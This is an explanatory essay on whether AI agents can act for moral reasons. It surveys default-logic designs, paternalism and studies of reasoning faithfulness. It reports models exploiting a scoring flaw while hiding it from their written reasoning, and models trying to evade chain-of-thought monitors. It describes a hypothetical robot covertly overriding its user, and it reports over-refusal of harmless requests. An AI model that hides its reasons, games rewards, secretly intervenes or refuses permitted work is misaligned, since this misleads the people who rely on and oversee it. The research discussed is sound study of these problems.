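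Chai and Railton reach a similar position by thinking about how people raise children. Parents don't teach a child to obey every adult, because some adults are mistaken or abusive. From age three or four, children in a range of cultures start to resist requests they see as harmful or unfair. Some designers and users of AI also have bad purposes, so an agent entirely under their control would not be safe.

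Chai and Railton therefore want AI agents to align with core ethical principles and core epistemic principles, which concern evidence and belief. Their examples include limits on harm, coercion, deception and breaking agreements, and support for cooperation and basic rights. People already apply such principles to corporations, which pursue goals without a single mind or moral emotions. But rules are not enough, because an agent needs skills acquired through practice to apply a principle to a particular situation.

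Chai and Railton also argue that AI agents would have their own reason to adopt these principles, since any agent can pursue its goals more easily in a society that limits domination and deception. This argument is persuasive for an agent that needs others' cooperation, but less so for one powerful enough to dominate them. They reply that the other agents, human and artificial, would share an interest in stopping such an agent. Even so, an agent that avoided deception only for its own benefit would not be acting out of concern for the people it might deceive.

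### The case against letting an agent judge

The main danger is that the agent's judgement may be wrong and people may find it hard to correct. In an assistance game, when the robot misreads a person's goal, the person's objection is evidence about what the goal actually is. But a robot that has judged the goal to be bad may take the same objection as further evidence that the person has that goal.

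Sparks and Wright reply that people would still have a central role. In Aristotle's view, only humans can have human virtues, and the feelings involved in those virtues are the main evidence about which actions are good. A machine trying to learn what is good for people could therefore never ignore what they do and believe. But Sparks and Wright say it should not treat the behaviour of obviously vicious people as a guide to what is good for them. The machine would have to decide who those people are, and it could make its worst mistakes in that decision.

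The paper concedes that this reply does not fully answer the charge of paternalism. Ebenezer may have a right to be wrong about his own good, and reasonable people disagree about what a good life is. As a possible compromise, the paper suggests a principle from John Stuart Mill, that an AI should defer to people except when their choices would harm others. Under this principle, the robot would help Ebenezer make money but could still refuse to pack the library's book.

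Sparks and Wright's last concern is whether such an agent is feasible. It would have to learn how things contribute to a good life as well as what people choose, and they accept that inferring good ends from behaviour is less secure than inferring preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour does not determine preferences either. Assuming that people mostly aim at what is good for them could narrow the possibilities, but only if the designers' idea of the good is roughly right.

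Chai and Railton also acknowledge the risks. They call the creation of many autonomous agents without social emotions "a problem of unknown dimensions". Natural selection has favoured people with these emotions, but AI agents have no such history.

Once an agent has reached a judgement, allowing it to refuse openly is much safer than allowing it to intervene. If the robot wrongly refuses to pack a book, the woman can pack it herself, but if it secretly returns the book to the library, she may not find out in time to object.

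Refusing well still takes judgement. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, describes an experiment in which researchers asked language models for help in getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules. The researchers generated the requests from real cases on online forums, and helping would have harmed nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests at nearly the same high rate as requests they should have refused. Grok was equally undiscriminating but erred towards helping, including with many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

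### The argument that machines do not act for reasons

So far, both sides have assumed that a machine could respond to a reason. To explain what this would require, Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes a reason *why* someone did something from a reason *for which* they did it. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping is only a reason why they missed it. If they see a doctor about constantly oversleeping, it is a reason for which they act. A robot's program and surroundings likewise explain why it moves as it does. Sandis asks whether a robot can also act in light of considerations it takes to favour the action.

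Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that today's opaque "black-box" models do not. The immediate target is the claim that software for explaining a model's output can reveal the model's reasons. The argument runs as follows:

1. There are two main accounts of what it is to explain a decision by the decision-maker's reasons. One looks for causes or dispositions in the decision-maker, and the other interprets the decision so that it makes sense from the decision-maker's point of view.
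2. On the causal account, the decision-maker must also regard the consideration as counting in favour of the decision. It is unclear how the internal states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude.
3. On the interpretive account, the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer accurately why the decision seemed worthwhile. Black-box models and the software that explains them do not meet these conditions.
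4. Therefore, neither account allows such software to reveal a model's reasons.

One reply to the second premise is that something can be unclear without being impossible. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) agrees that existing AI systems lack mental states and respond poorly to moral reasons, but argues that a future system could be a moral agent even without consciousness. The third premise is more convincing for a program that only sorts images than for a language model, which can at least answer questions about its decisions, though experiments are needed to test whether its answers are accurate.

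Some researchers reply that human decisions are just as opaque as those of AI systems, and people still accept one another's reasons. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that the two are not equally opaque.

In the doctoral thesis *Decision-makers without Reasons* (March 2026), Graff goes further and argues that AI systems do not have moral reasons, because having them depends on sharing in a human "form of life", a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* describes sharing in this form of life as belonging to a moral community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible. Graff thinks AI systems do not share in it and will not in the foreseeable future.

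Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, challenges the assumption that only agents can have normative reasons. On this view, there is a reason for a smoke detector to sound when exposed to smoke, and for a Venus flytrap to close around its prey. If Watkins is right, there can be a reason for a robot to leave out the library book even if the robot isn't an agent. But this doesn't make the reason a moral one, or mean that the robot acts *for* it. A smoke detector, for example, responds to smoke without regarding it as a reason for anything.

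A robot might still respond to the right features of a situation without having reasons. Graff considers this possible in limited domains but not across a wide range of situations, because AI systems lack people's uncodified skill of noticing what matters morally. Lazar and colleagues report results that count against this view, at least for text. They asked language models to identify the morally relevant features of 1,000 short written cases, and adding irrelevant details or a surrounding chat made little difference to the models' answers. They also report that models identify such features better than people do, including philosophers.

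But Lazar points out that whoever reduces a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already picked out most of what matters. The woman's robot would have to notice the stamp among everything else in the room.

### Reasons as defaults

Nair and Horty (2014) observe in *The Logic of Reasons* that neither standard logic nor decision theory uses the concept of a reason. Decision theory ranks actions by their expected value, which doesn't record what counts for or against each one. Horty instead treats a reason as the premise of a default rule, which supports a conclusion unless something defeats it. If you have promised to meet Emma for lunch, you should normally go. But if you pass your friend Max drowning in a canal on the way, you should rescue him instead, although your promise was still a reason to go.

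Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use this logic in a design for an artificial agent. The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about, and any of them may fall into the water. If the agent walks onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. It has two default rules:

- δ₁: if a person is on the bridge, wait
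- δ₂: if a person is drowning, rescue them.

The full theory is a triple ⟨W, D, <⟩. W contains the facts, including which actions are incompatible. D contains the default rules, and < ranks them, so δ₁ < δ₂ means that rescuing takes priority over waiting. A fact *triggers* a rule by making its premise true. A triggered rule *defeats* a lower-ranked one if their conclusions are incompatible. The agent looks for a "proper scenario", a set of exactly those rules that are triggered, undefeated and free of conflict with the rest of the set.

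| Facts | Ranking | Proper scenarios | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on bridge | Any | {δ₁} | Waits |
| Person drowning | Any | {δ₂} | Rescues |
| Both, and it can do both | Any | {δ₁, δ₂} | Does both |
| Both, but it can do only one | δ₁ < δ₂ | {δ₂} | Rescues |
| Both, but it can do only one | None | {δ₁} or {δ₂} | Chooses a scenario at random |

The agent then rules out every movement that conflicts with the chosen scenario and picks the best remaining one for delivering the package. It therefore still pursues its ordinary goal, but only within the limits set by the reasons.

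Acting on one consistent set of rules avoids a problem that Nair and Horty describe. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. The first obligation seems to imply that you ought to meet Sam *or* throw him into a canal, since meeting him would satisfy that too. Combined with the second obligation, this implies that you ought to throw him into a canal. An agent that never combines the conflicting obligations cannot reach this conclusion.

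The agent in Baum and colleagues' design starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge", which can be a person or a program. If it has learned both rules but not how to rank them, it might wait while someone drowns. The judge then tells it that it should have rescued the person *because the person was drowning*. The agent ranks the rescue rule, δ₂, above the rule it followed, and rescues people in similar cases from then on. An ordinary penalty would have told the agent only that waiting was wrong, without identifying the fact that made it wrong.

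A reason can also lose its force without being outweighed. Suppose the woman says "put that in the box", which gives the robot a reason to pack the book in front of her. The robot then learns that she was talking to her brother on the phone about a lamp. Her words no longer count in favour of packing the book, though nothing counts against it. Nair and Horty call this undercutting, and argue that the metaphor of weighing reasons does not capture it. *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) extends the logic to such cases, and to cases where the agent must work out which reasons take priority.

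One limitation of a strict ranking is that no number of minor reasons can together defeat a single higher-ranked one. Graff's thesis develops a version that gives rules numerical values, so that reasons can add up, and sketches how a system could learn these values from examples.

Baum and colleagues describe the design but don't test it. Programmers have to tell the agent which states contain a drowning person and which movements count as a rescue, so the design assumes somebody has already solved the grounding problem. It also has no method yet for handling inconsistent feedback. An agent whose judge taught it bad reasons would follow them as closely as good ones. Baum and colleagues therefore distinguish between being justified by the reasons an agent has and being justified by the reasons that really apply.

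### Whether stated reasons are the ones that move a model

In Baum and colleagues' design, anyone can delete a rule to check whether it affects the agent. Language models have no such list of rules, but they can write out their reasoning before they answer. Sarkar (2024) argues that what they write is not really an explanation, because it doesn't accurately reflect the process that produced the output.

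In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

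Researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a particular wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

These results show that written reasoning can leave out a decisive influence, but this may happen less often in harder tasks than the results suggest. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) tested tasks in which the models needed to write out intermediate steps to succeed. The models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning, unless they had substantial help. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the model needs it to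 reach the answer.

Zhao and colleagues found that some safety gains remained even when the explanations were corrupted, which is further evidence that an agent may not act on the reason available to it.

Another check is whether a model's judgements are coherent across many cases. Lazar notes that language models can easily justify any side of a question. If their judgements had to be coherent, their justifications would be more likely to reflect what drives those judgements. To test coherence, Lazar and colleagues wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a slightly better outcome than the last. The models agreed with the intended order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then had them compare each statement with unrelated ones. A coherent model should favour a statement more often the higher it is on its ladder. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent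 for coherence, compared with 10 per cent for a model without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Lazar warns that these forced choices are not meant to predict what models do in real situations.

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team, which does this for the company's models, is having some success translating that activity into text, as Jack Lindsey reported in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026). The team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

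### Training that conveys reasons

A model that has learned only which responses to avoid may fail in situations unlike those in its training. In "Teaching Claude Why", Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) used older versions of Anthropic's Claude to test whether broader training, including training on the reasons for good behaviour, carries over better.

When a model was trained to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

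The result of the advice training is the most interesting, because giving advice is very different from facing temptation yourself. A model that had only memorised what to do in certain situations would have had little to transfer from one to the other. One would expect this transfer if the model had learned reasons, but it could also have picked up a generally better-behaved character without being guided by any particular reason.

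Lindsey is less optimistic about such training in general, writing that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods generalize and others don't. Lazar's ladder test points to a similar problem, since the models seemed more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training than on more distant ones. Lazar has yet to test whether the training explains this.

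### Acting for a reason or citing one

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) distinguishes conforming to a norm from being committed to it. A committed person may break the norm by mistake, but will accept criticism and try to do better. A system can also follow a norm without being committed to it.

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test that doesn't require finding beliefs inside the system. A committed system should change its strategy when its limits change, so that it keeps performing as well as those limits allow. Suppose the robot normally looks for library stamps, and dirt on its camera makes them unreadable. A robot committed to not packing other people's books would clean the lens or ask the woman about each book, whereas one that merely conformed would pack every book if it saw no stamp.

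The reasons the robot gives also matter. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that giving a reason means taking on commitments. Someone who gives a reason has to repair or withdraw it when it conflicts with something else they have said. If the robot says it left out a book because the library owns it, but packs another library book a minute later, it has to explain the difference or give up the reason.

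The most direct way to test whether an agent acts for the reason it gives is to vary the facts. Suppose a robot leaves out a stamped book and says, "It belongs to the library." The robot may have left the book out because the library owns it, or it may have learned to avoid stamps and to produce a suitable sentence afterwards.

| New situation | If ownership moves the robot | If only the stamp does |
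|---|---|---|
| The library has sold her a stamped book | Packs it | Leaves it out |
| A borrowed book has a loan slip but no stamp | Leaves it out | Packs it |
| A neighbour's umbrella is among the things she is giving away | Leaves it out | Packs it |

The robot's behaviour should also stay the same when nobody will ask for an explanation. A robot that passes such tests in many unfamiliar situations acts for the reason in the sense that matters most to the woman and the library, because they can rely on it. Graff could still object that the robot doesn't regard ownership as counting in favour of anything, and these tests would not show whether it does.

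A robot can pass the tests and still act for a bad reason. It might just as reliably leave out every book worth more than £10, on the principle that people shouldn't give away valuable things. This is a bad reason because the woman is entitled to give away an expensive book she owns. To find out whether the robot can do better, she could tell it that she is entitled to do this and see whether it packs her expensive books and still leaves out the library's.
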